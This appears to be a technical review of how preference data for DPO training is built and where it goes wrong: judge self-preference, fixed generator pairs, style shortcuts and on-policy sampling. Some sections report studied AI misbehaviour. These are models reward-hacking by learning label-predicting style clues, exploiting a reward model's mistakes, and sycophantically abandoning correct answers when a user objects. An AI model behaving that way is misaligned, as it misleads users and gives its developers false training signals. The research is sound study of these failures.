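Suppose four completions are equally good and one is GPT-4's. A fair judge would rank GPT-4's first a quarter of the time. With several options, the natural extension of Bradley–Terry gives each one a chance proportional to *e* raised to its score. A bonus of 0.4 then raises GPT-4's chance to:

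$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+3}\approx33.2\%$$

The increase is 8.2 points on 23.5% of prompts, so the bonus would change the chosen completion for about 1.9% of the dataset. If GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same bonus, about 3.6% would change.

The real bonus may be smaller. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, same-family answers got 55.1% of the support on average, where 50% would be neutral. That corresponds to a *b* of about 0.2. However, they counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties, which pulls the figure towards 50%.

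Self-preference therefore probably changed only a small share of UltraFeedback's chosen completions, though all in favour of one style.

Models related to the judge are harder to avoid. Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and UltraLM were all trained on text from OpenAI models, and they account for seven of the 17 generators. Adding the two OpenAI models makes nine, and about 97% of prompts would include at least one of these nine. Most of the training text came from models older than GPT-4, so the judge's bias towards the related models may be small, as it was for the more distantly related models in Li and colleagues' test.

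### When the bonus cancels

Let *q* be a completion's quality and *b* the judge's bonus for its own kind. If one model writes both completions, either both get the bonus or neither does. The difference between their scores is then:

$$(q_1+b)-(q_2+b)=q_1-q_2$$

If all completions come from one model with varied settings, any bonus GPT-4 gives to its own or related models cancels when it compares two of them, even if GPT-4 wrote both. If the completions come from several models, the bonus cancels only for pairs in which both completions earn the same amount.

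A liking for probable text doesn't cancel. Let ℓ be the average log-probability that the judge gives to a completion's tokens, and *c* the strength of the liking. The difference is now:

$$(q_1+c\,\ell_1)-(q_2+c\,\ell_2)=(q_1-q_2)+c\,(\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

Two completions from one model usually have different values of ℓ, so the last term remains. Suppose *c* is 0.58. Awuni and colleagues found an average gap in ℓ of 0.69 between same-family and other text, which would give a bonus of 0.4. If the typical token has a probability of 50% in one of the model's two completions and 40% in the other, the gap is only 0.22, and the more probable completion wins 53% of the time at equal quality.

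That is a much weaker bias than 60%, but it can affect every pair in the dataset, not only those that include the judge's own completions. A higher temperature produces less probable wording, so the same bias may lead the judge to mark down a completion for being unusual even when it is just as good. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer predictable phrasing.

Shared mistakes don't cancel out either. If GPT-4 has wrongly learned that a soft yolk takes ten minutes, most of its completions will give that time, and it may mark down a correct one when it judges them. The 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured shows how often a strong judge can stick to a wrong answer, whether from self-preference or poor judgement.

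### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to keep models from the judge's family out of the pool, as *Thomson* does. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives similar advice for benchmarks, but warns that some bias may remain because different models learn from overlapping text. Excluding a family adds no requests, but it can remove good generators. For example, UltraFeedback would have lost GPT-4 and many of the dataset's best completions.

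A developer who wants to keep those completions can send only the affected prompts to another judge. For UltraFeedback, that would mean using a judge from a different family for the 42.6% of prompts with an OpenAI completion. The number of requests stays the same. All the completions to a prompt should go to the same judge, because the two judges may differ in strictness.

Using several judges for every prompt costs more. UltraFeedback needed about 256,000 requests for its aspect scores, so three judges would need about 768,000. The results also depend on the mix of judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across model families.

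Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull ten judges' ratings towards their consensus. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But if most judges share a bias, such as favouring long answers, the bias remains in the consensus. An especially accurate judge can also get slightly worse as the method pulls its ratings towards the others'.

Rewriting completions in a common style before judging has given mixed results. Li and colleagues used a small Qwen model to remove stylistic habits from their students' answers. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Doing this for UltraFeedback would mean rewriting about 256,000 completions and checking that their meaning hadn't changed. The developer could still train on the original text and use the rewritten versions only for scoring.

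In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared several remedies on human-labelled pairs. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model trained on its output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than wrongly rejected it:

| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changing the judge's instructions | 18.3 |
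| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Only the last method helped much, though reasoning before the verdict gave a small improvement. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, especially when the reasoning was long. But when Roytburg and colleagues added their matched answers, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves more. Reasoning also makes every verdict longer and more expensive.

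Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average. UltraFeedback already scores aspects separately, but it asks for ratings instead of direct choices. Comparing every pair among four completions in both orders would take 12 requests per prompt, compared with UltraFeedback's four, one for each aspect.

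Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the self and family bonuses from human scores and subtracting them from the judge's scores. The main cost is the human labels, since applying the correction costs almost nothing. With 400 independent pairs of equal quality, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 60% from 50%. At a dollar or more per label, labelling those pairs costs at least $400, plus the cost of finding them. Subtracting an average bonus can't fix every label, and the estimate may not hold for a different judge or kind of task.

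## When style reveals which completion was preferred

A developer can avoid self-preference by replacing the judge with a fixed pair of models and always marking the stronger model's completion as chosen. But any difference between the two models' writing then predicts the label, including habits unrelated to quality, and a model trained on these labels can learn those habits as style shortcuts.

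### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The argument for fixed pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues. They propose that a model can learn from a pair even when both completions are worse than what it already writes, provided the chosen one is better than the rejected one. Fine-tuning on the chosen completions alone would pull the model down to their level. DPO trains on the difference between the two, so the model may continue in the direction of that difference and end up better than either.

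Their clearest demonstration used bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, when asked to include bold sections, wrote 5.9 of them on average. Geng and colleagues generated completions with exact numbers of sections and trained copies of the model on them:

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating completions with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
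| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections in both | 6.1 |

After learning to prefer three sections to two, the model put almost every word in bold. This supports the hypothesis, because no completion in the data had more than three sections. It also shows the danger of style shortcuts, since one extra heading in every chosen completion was enough to make the model's answers unreadable.

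The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed the strongest generators from UltraFeedback, leaving only completions from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate the chosen completions lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the ideal. The student improves if:

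$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\times\text{overlap}$$

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. That figure assumes the teachers' errors are random, an assumption that a consistent writing habit violates.

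### Using model size instead of a judge

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took Tülu 3's prompts and had Qwen2.5 3B write every chosen completion and Qwen2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They then trained the 8B Tülu 3 model from the point just before its preference training:

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
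| Tülu 3's own data, with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The best fixed pair and Tülu 3's data are effectively tied, since Geng and colleagues trained with five random seeds and reported the best run, as Tülu 3's developers did. The tie is still impressive because GPT-4o gave the 3B model's completions an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for Tülu 3's chosen completions, and generating the fixed-pair data took about 6% as much computation.

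As a check on whether model size was a good enough label, GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the model worse than it was without preference training. They suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected completions that were much better than its own.

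*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen completions and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. The two papers' findings overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues also got weaker results when the chosen completions came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, and found that improving those completions helped little once they reached the trained model's level.

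### What do models learn from these pairs?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which differences between completions a model learns from. They trained Nemotron 8B on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. Pairs in which a completion from s1 7B was chosen over one from s1 3B, both weak models, worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong.

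In the next experiment, s1 3B still generated the rejected completions, while stronger and stronger models generated the chosen ones. Mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose. A larger gap in strength between the generators therefore seems to help most outside the subject of the training data.

In another experiment, Lee, Zhou and colleagues had one model write both completions and tried every combination of right and wrong final answers. Nemotron 8B's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. It improved even when the chosen completion had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer.

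Researchers concluded that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. They used gpt-oss-120b as a judge to score each completion on five aspects of its reasoning, then selected the pairs with the widest score gaps. On hard problems, 5,000 selected pairs gave results within 0.65 points of the full set of 16,500. Selecting by step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) worked most consistently.

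The experiment behind this last finding can't separate step coherence from strategy coherence well, because 87.1% of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gaps in step coherence were also among the 1,000 with the widest gaps in strategy coherence. It also didn't include a comparison with randomly assigned labels, so some of the improvement from wrong-over-right pairs could come from differences in style or length, or from DPO on this kind of text regardless of the labels.

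### How a habit predicts the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues object that a fixed pair builds a style shortcut into the whole dataset. Suppose the model that writes the chosen completions uses bold text in a share *p* of them, and the other model uses it in a share *q*. Someone who sees only the bold text tries to guess which completion is the chosen one. They pick the one with bold text, and toss a coin if both or neither have it. Their accuracy is:

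$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q)$$

If *q* is larger than *p*, they can pick the completion without bold text instead, so the general formula is ½ + |*p* − *q*|/2. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the calculation goes like this:

| Where the bold text is | Share of pairs | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen completion only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 56% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 12% |
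| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 7% |
| Rejected completion only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

A feature that gives nothing away would have an accuracy of 50%.

The formula holds even without Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models write independently of each other. Accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the "chosen only" and "rejected only" shares. That difference is *p* − *q* however the two completions are related, because the pairs in which both have the feature cancel out. The formula therefore works for any preference dataset, including one with a judge, if *p* and *q* are the feature's rates among chosen and rejected completions, which a developer can find by counting.

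Testing each style feature separately can miss a strong shortcut. Even if no single feature accurately predicts which completion was preferred, a trained model can combine many weak clues.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why DPO uses such clues. DPO lowers its loss by making the trained model's preferences predict the labels, and both style and quality can help with that. A feature can help because it is more common in chosen completions, or because it tends to accompany something that makes an answer better. Both patterns come from how the developer produced the data, so collecting more pairs the same way doesn't remove the shortcut.

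### When does a pool cancel the shortcut?

With several pairs of generators, the gaps between their rates can cancel. Suppose three pairs contribute equally to a dataset, with *p* − *q* values of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.1. Separately, the pairs would give accuracies of 75%, 65% and 55%. Together, their average gap is +0.1, so the accuracy across the dataset is 55%.

The gap disappears completely only if the label depends solely on real quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If stronger models share a style, the gaps all have the same sign. Gaps of +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1 average +0.3, which gives 65%, and adding more models with the same tendency won't lower that figure. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give length as an example, since stronger models may write longer answers on average.

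The gaps also have to cancel within each kind of prompt. Suppose the model writing the chosen completions puts its final answer in a box for 90% of mathematics prompts, the other model does so for 10%, and the rates are reversed for coding prompts. If the prompts are split evenly between the two subjects, the overall gap is zero. But the trained model can tell mathematics from code, and within each subject the presence or absence of a box predicts the label 90% of the time. Using one fixed pair for mathematics and another for code would therefore not fix the problem.

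### Testing the objection

Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the completions and a judge labelled them. They kept the prompts, had Qwen3 4B write new chosen completions and Qwen3 0.6B new rejected ones, and trained six chat models on each version. These are the changes in average score across seven benchmarks, in points:

| Trained model | Many generators and a judge | Fixed pair |
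|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The fixed pair did worse for every model. Four other fixed pairs, from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, didn't eliminate the difference. However, the two datasets differ in more than the number of generators. A judge labelled one, while the labels in the other were based on model size. The completions also came from different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to style.

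Length was an obvious clue in some of the fixed pairs. The chosen completion was the longer one in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. In the OLMo 2 pairs, it was longer slightly less than half the time. Those pairs also gave poor results, so length can't fully explain the problem.

To look for other clues, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems. It used 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, but not length. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen completion above a random rejected one, was 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length difference and 100% on another pair that they picked as an extreme case. Guessing would score 50%. This is strong evidence that formatting can reveal the label, though only for two pairs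 and one kind of problem. It doesn't prove that the trained models relied on formatting.

They also measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit reward is higher for the chosen completion than for the rejected one. It was about 27% higher with the fixed pairs than with the original dataset. They interpret this as reward hacking because benchmark scores didn't improve to match. In their view, the models learned to predict the labels from clues unrelated to quality.

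That is plausible, but there is a more benign explanation for part of the difference. A judge makes mistakes and has to decide near-ties, so its labels are harder to predict than those from a rule that always favours the same model. The fixed pairs may also have differed more in quality. Curci and colleagues treat the quality difference as equal in both datasets, but the completions weren't the same.

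### Adding generators without adding a judge

Their last experiment is a more direct test of whether variety helps. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they picked two tiers and one model from each, and the model from the higher tier wrote the chosen completion. They also tried pooling seven models, all of which they had already used in the fixed pairs, with the larger models writing the chosen completions. These are the average gains in points:

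| Trained model | Average fixed pair | Seven models | Nine models | Original dataset with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Data from nine generators beat the average fixed pair for three of the four trained models, but not for Mistral, which was one of the nine. Most of the advantage came from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the nine-model data scored about 0.4 points higher for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, but 1.1 lower for Qwen1.5 and 0.3 lower for Mistral.

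The IFEval gains may come from a wider quality gap. The top-tier generators scored between 71% and 77% on that benchmark, and the bottom tier between 16% and 47%, so many pairs contrasted a model that follows instructions with one that often doesn't. The seven-model pool is a cleaner test because it reuses the earlier generators. It beat the average fixed pair by only about a quarter of a point, averaged over the four trained models. This difference is in the direction Curci and colleagues predicted, but it is too small to be conclusive.

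In the nine-model design, a trained model could still predict some labels by recognising style, because Gemma 2 27B's completions were always chosen and Yi 6B's were always rejected. Only the middle tier's completions were chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. A judge would sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, making style a less reliable guide to the label.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

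Geng and colleagues found that a fixed pair matches judged data, but Curci and colleagues found that it falls well short. Several things could explain the difference.

*The missing judge* is probably not the main reason. When GPT-4o relabelled Geng and colleagues' pairs, it reversed 19.5% of the labels. Suppose the two models' rates of using some stylistic feature differ by 0.5. If the reversals had nothing to do with style, they would shrink that gap to 0.5 × (0.805 − 0.195), or about 0.31, and guessing the preferred completion from the feature would be right about 65% of the time instead of 75%. Yet training on the new labels didn't improve the model, which suggests that any shortcut in that dataset did little harm.

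The choice of generators doesn't seem to explain it either. One of Curci and colleagues' five fixed pairs was Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, and it changed the averages of four trained models by −0.14 to +0.32 points. Olmo 3's preference data includes pairs from the same two generators, and its developers found that these pairs and the judged ones complemented each other.

*The trained model* may matter more. The successful tests used 7B and 8B models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Curci and colleagues mostly used finished chat models, which may have had less to learn from this kind of contrast. But OLMo 2 1B, the one model they tested straight after supervised fine-tuning, gained 4.80 points from the original dataset and lost 0.14 on average with the fixed pairs. So the stage of training can't explain the disagreement by itself, though model size might.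 A 1B model could be more likely to learn an easy clue than a subtle difference in quality.

The training settings also differed. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often damaged models trained on fixed pairs, while 10⁻⁷ often worked best. Their first comparison didn't include the lower rates they searched in later runs, which may have put the fixed pair at a disadvantage. Geng and colleagues searched lower rates from the start and also varied the amount of data. A developer who uses a fixed pair will probably need to spend more effort on tuning.

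In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen completions were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 776). The researchers suspect that the weaker models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition would do no harm. In the later study, by contrast, the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs favored longer answers.

The most likely explanation is that fixed pairs do create shortcuts, and the damage depends on the trained model and the training settings. A good way to check would be to train an 8B model on both of Curci and colleagues' datasets with Geng and colleagues' settings.

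### Traits that don't show in the completions

A fixed pair can also pass on a trait that no single completion shows. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

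Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained copies on different parts of the preference data. The copy trained only on pairs that always preferred Qwen3 32B's completion over Qwen3 0.6B's gave in 35% of the time. When they reversed the labels, the rate was 0.6%. Training only on the judged pairs caused less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

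Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model seems to have learned this difference. In tests with 15 fixed pairs from three model families, the ratio of the two generators' rates predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The completions looked harmless. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer. Chosen completions agreed with the user's view 5.9% of the time and rejected ones 6.4%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it. Counting visible features, as the formula requires, would have missed this problem.

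A varied pool with a judge reduced the effect but may not remove it. Tülu 3's original judged data slightly lowered the rate of giving in, while replacing its completions with the Qwen3 fixed pair more than doubled the rate. Blank and colleagues suggest that judged pairs can still pass on some of the trait because stronger models tend to give in more often and also write more of the chosen completions. A pool has the same weakness when its strong models share a style.

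The result also helps explain how a fixed pair can score well on benchmarks and still do harm. A benchmark that uses each question only once can't detect this trait. The evidence covers only 7B and 8B models and one kind of test.

### One model with varied settings

Curci and colleagues don't apply their formula to completions from one model. The extension here is inferred from the formula, and the numbers are invented.

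Call the two groups of sampling settings A and B. A feature appears in a share *p_A* of the completions with settings A and *p_B* of those with settings B. If the completion with settings A is the chosen one in a share *a* of the pairs, and the choice doesn't depend on the feature itself, the accuracy is:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|(2a-1)(p_A-p_B)\big|$$

With identical settings, *p_A* equals *p_B*, so the accuracy is 50% before accounting for the judge's preferences. Changing only the random seed does not affect this.

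A low and a high temperature act like two generators. Suppose the model writes numbered lists in 60% of its completions at a low temperature and 40% at a high one:

| How often the low-temperature completion is chosen | Accuracy of guessing by numbered lists |
|---|---|
| Always | 60% |
| 70% of the time | 54% |
| Half the time | 50% |

Different system prompts can create a wider gap in style than different temperatures. A developer who asks one model for an excellent answer and a mediocre one, then labels them by the request, has in effect compared two models and always preferred the same one. If the first prompt produces bold text 80% of the time and the second 30%, picking the completion with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, again identifies the preferred one 75% of the time.

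The safest way to vary the settings is to change them between prompts and use the same settings for every completion to a given prompt. The dataset still has some variety, but the settings can't reveal which completion in a pair was preferred.

The judge's taste remains in every design that uses a judge. Let *D* be the share of pairs in which exactly one completion has the feature, and *w* the share of those pairs in which the judge prefers the one that has it. The accuracy is then:

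$$\tfrac12+D\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose a judge picks the completion with bold text 60% of the time when only one has it and the two are equally good:

| Source of the two completions | Pairs in which only one has bold text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model that uses bold text 95% of the time | 9.5% | 51% |
| One model that uses it half the time | 50% | 55% |
| Two models that use it 80% and 30% of the time | 62% | 56% |

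If all the completions come from one model with consistent formatting, GPT-4's style preferences have less effect on which one it chooses. But if the developer samples many completions and keeps only the best and worst, GPT-4 has more chances to pick one in a style it favors and one without it, which probably makes style a better predictor of which completion was preferred.

Length is hard to hold constant even with identical settings. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes sampling four completions from one model, all at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The developers still removed pairs, at least from the safety data, in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

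### Teaching the model to ignore a feature

A developer who knows which stylistic feature reveals the preferred completion can add *ties*, pairs of equally good completions that differ only in that feature. For the soft-boiled egg prompt, one completion could give the time in a plain sentence and the other could give the same time in bold. The developer picks one at random to label as chosen.

If *m* is the difference between the trained model's implicit rewards for the two completions, the average DPO loss on a tie is:

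$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is lowest when *m* is zero, at about 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when *m* is 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards no preference between the two styles.

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already rates both completions equally. Moya and colleagues suggest training once on the ordinary pairs, measuring *m* for each candidate tie, and keeping the ties with the largest values in either direction. In their tests, ties selected this way reduced the reliance on style about as much as a larger number of random ones. The method requires changing the style without changing the content, so it suits bold text and similar features much better than a hidden trait such as giving in to objections.

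## Matching completions to the model being trained

A preference pair can teach a model very little if the model would never have written either completion, even when the label is correct and there is no style shortcut. This is the main argument for on-policy data, and several experiments support it. Other experiments find that a model learns more from *outside* completions (those written by other models), and some of the best results come from mixing on-policy and outside completions.

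### How DPO can lower its loss without changing the answers

DPO compares the two completions only with each other, so its loss can fall even if the trained model would rarely write either of them.

Suppose the trained model gives two answers to the soft-boiled egg prompt about equally often, six minutes and ten minutes. A pair from other models contrasts a fuller answer with an essay on nutrients, and the trained model would write each of those about once in 10,000 attempts. These invented figures show three possible results of training:

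| Completion | Before | After its own pair | After the outside pair | After the outside pair, if both outside completions become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, six minutes | 49.99% | 89.98% | 49.99% | 49.995% |
| Own, ten minutes | 49.99% | 10.00% | 49.99% | 49.995% |
| Outside, fuller answer | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.009% |
| Outside, nutrients | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

In all three results, the chosen completion ends up nine times as likely as the rejected one, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.589. Training on the model's own pair raises the share of good answers users get from 50% to 90%, while training on the outside pair changes that share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In the last column, both outside completions have become less likely, which DPO allows because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

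The example treats every completion as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one text also affects similar ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a proof that DPO leaves the probability of a good completion unchanged if the training data doesn't contain it. The proof doesn't account for this effect, which is how the bold-heading experiment could produce answers unlike any in its data.

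The same paper derives where DPO would end up if training continued until the loss could fall no further:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of *y* among the chosen and the rejected completions. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a completion twice as common among the chosen ones as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024. That would lift the fuller egg answer from 0.01% to about 9%, if the factor for the model's own answers stayed at 1. In practice, developers stop after one or a few passes through the data, and most long texts start with a probability far below 0.01%.

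Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, studied why both probabilities often fall. They compared how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in the probability of the rejected completion, π⁻, and of the chosen one, π⁺:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen completion is nine times as likely as the rejected one, the DPO loss is nine times as sensitive to the rejected one. Researchers have concluded that DPO therefore gradually shifts toward suppressing rejected completions. Chosen completions then become less likely too, because they share many words and patterns with the rejected ones.

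The formula is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures sensitivity to absolute changes in probability, and a change of 0.1 percentage points is proportionally much larger for a rare completion than for a common one. DPO's loss is written in log-probabilities, and it is equally sensitive, in opposite directions, to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions.

Their small simulation is more persuasive. They trained a tiny network to pick among ten answers to each of four prompts, starting on-policy answers at a probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones at 0.02. When both the chosen and the rejected answers started at 0.12, the best answer's probability peaked at about 0.6, and little probability shifted to answers outside the data. More shifted in the other set-ups. However, the simulation trained on the same few pairs hundreds of times, which exaggerates the effect.

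### Experiments that favour the model's own completions

Yan and colleagues also ran a test on real models, Baichuan 2 13B and 33B, with prompts from MATH. The model being trained wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst with the official solution to hand. For the outside completions, the official solution was always the chosen one, and Qwen1.5 7B, an older and weaker model, wrote the rejected one. The table gives the share of answers that earned full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two mathematics tests:

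| Chosen completion | Rejected completion | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Official solution | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen1.5 7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Official solution | Qwen1.5 7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The model's own pairs worked best at both sizes. Training on fully outside pairs lowered the 13B model's score by 5.4 points but raised the 33B model's by 2.1, nearly as much as training on its own pairs did. In this design, a model can also infer the label from style, because an official solution reads quite differently from a model's attempt. The 13B model's drop may come from learning that difference in style and not from the low probability of the text.

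The Tülu 3 test avoids this problem because GPT-4o labelled all the pairs. Lambert and colleagues built three datasets from one set of prompts. In the first, other models wrote every completion. In the second, which they called "strictly on-policy", one completion in each pair came from the 8B model about to be trained. The third combined the two kinds of pair so that every model contributed equally.

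Lambert and colleagues chart the gain from including the trained model's completions but don't print the scores. None of the three datasets consisted of pairs in which the trained model wrote both completions, so the test supports adding some on-policy completions but can't show whether fully on-policy pairs would be even better.

Of the tests discussed here, only these two from 2024 used GPT-4 labels. The later studies all used reward models as judges, and when they took completions from UltraFeedback, they replaced GPT-4's labels so that one judge scored both datasets. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the results may not carry over exactly to a dataset that GPT-4 labels.

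In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM 9B in seven European languages. The model answered each of 20,000 prompts 64 times in each language, and a Skywork reward model scored the answers. They formed pairs using the rule that Xiao and colleagues recommend. They then repeated the process with answers from aya, a 3B model, and trained EuroLLM on those.

The difference between EuroLLM's own pairs and aya's is small, although the paper describes it as a sharp contrast. When the model was trained on all seven languages together, its own pairs beat aya's in five of them. Averaged over the seven, its own pairs raised the benchmark score by 0.4 points and aya's by 0.2. In Danish, aya's pairs did better, with a gain of 1.7 points against 1.1.

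Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to which model generated the data, not to the data's quality. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the outside generator was also the smaller model. In their main experiments, they sampled aya at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7. If they reused those aya completions, the 64 candidates for each prompt would have been unusually similar, with less contrast between the chosen and rejected completions.

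Generating new completions during training didn't help either. In a test on Danish, Zhang and colleagues had EuroLLM write 16 new answers per prompt throughout training and scored them with the same reward model. EuroLLM's score stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's, while training on the stored dataset raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that EuroLLM was learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The test covered one language and used a reduced number of samples, so the result is only suggestive.

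### Tasks with right answers and open-ended tasks

The average can hide opposite effects on different tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* compared the two sources with the same prompts, training method and reward model, then split the AlpacaEval 2 results by type of prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Type of prompt | Win rate with own pairs, compared with outside pairs |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
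| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the advantage of on-policy pairs didn't grow as answers got longer.

One plausible reason is that a model's own wrong solutions show which steps it gets wrong. A story or a film recommendation has many good answers, and a pool of models produces approaches that the trained model seldom tries. The evidence for the split is fairly weak, though, because AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts are divided among the categories, and a difference of three points could be due to chance.

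Llama 3.1's overall win rate was nearly the same when trained on outside pairs (27.9%) as when trained on its own (27.3%). A developer who mainly wants a general chat model may therefore skip sampling and use an existing dataset, as *SIMPLEMIX* suggests.

### When a stronger model's completions work better

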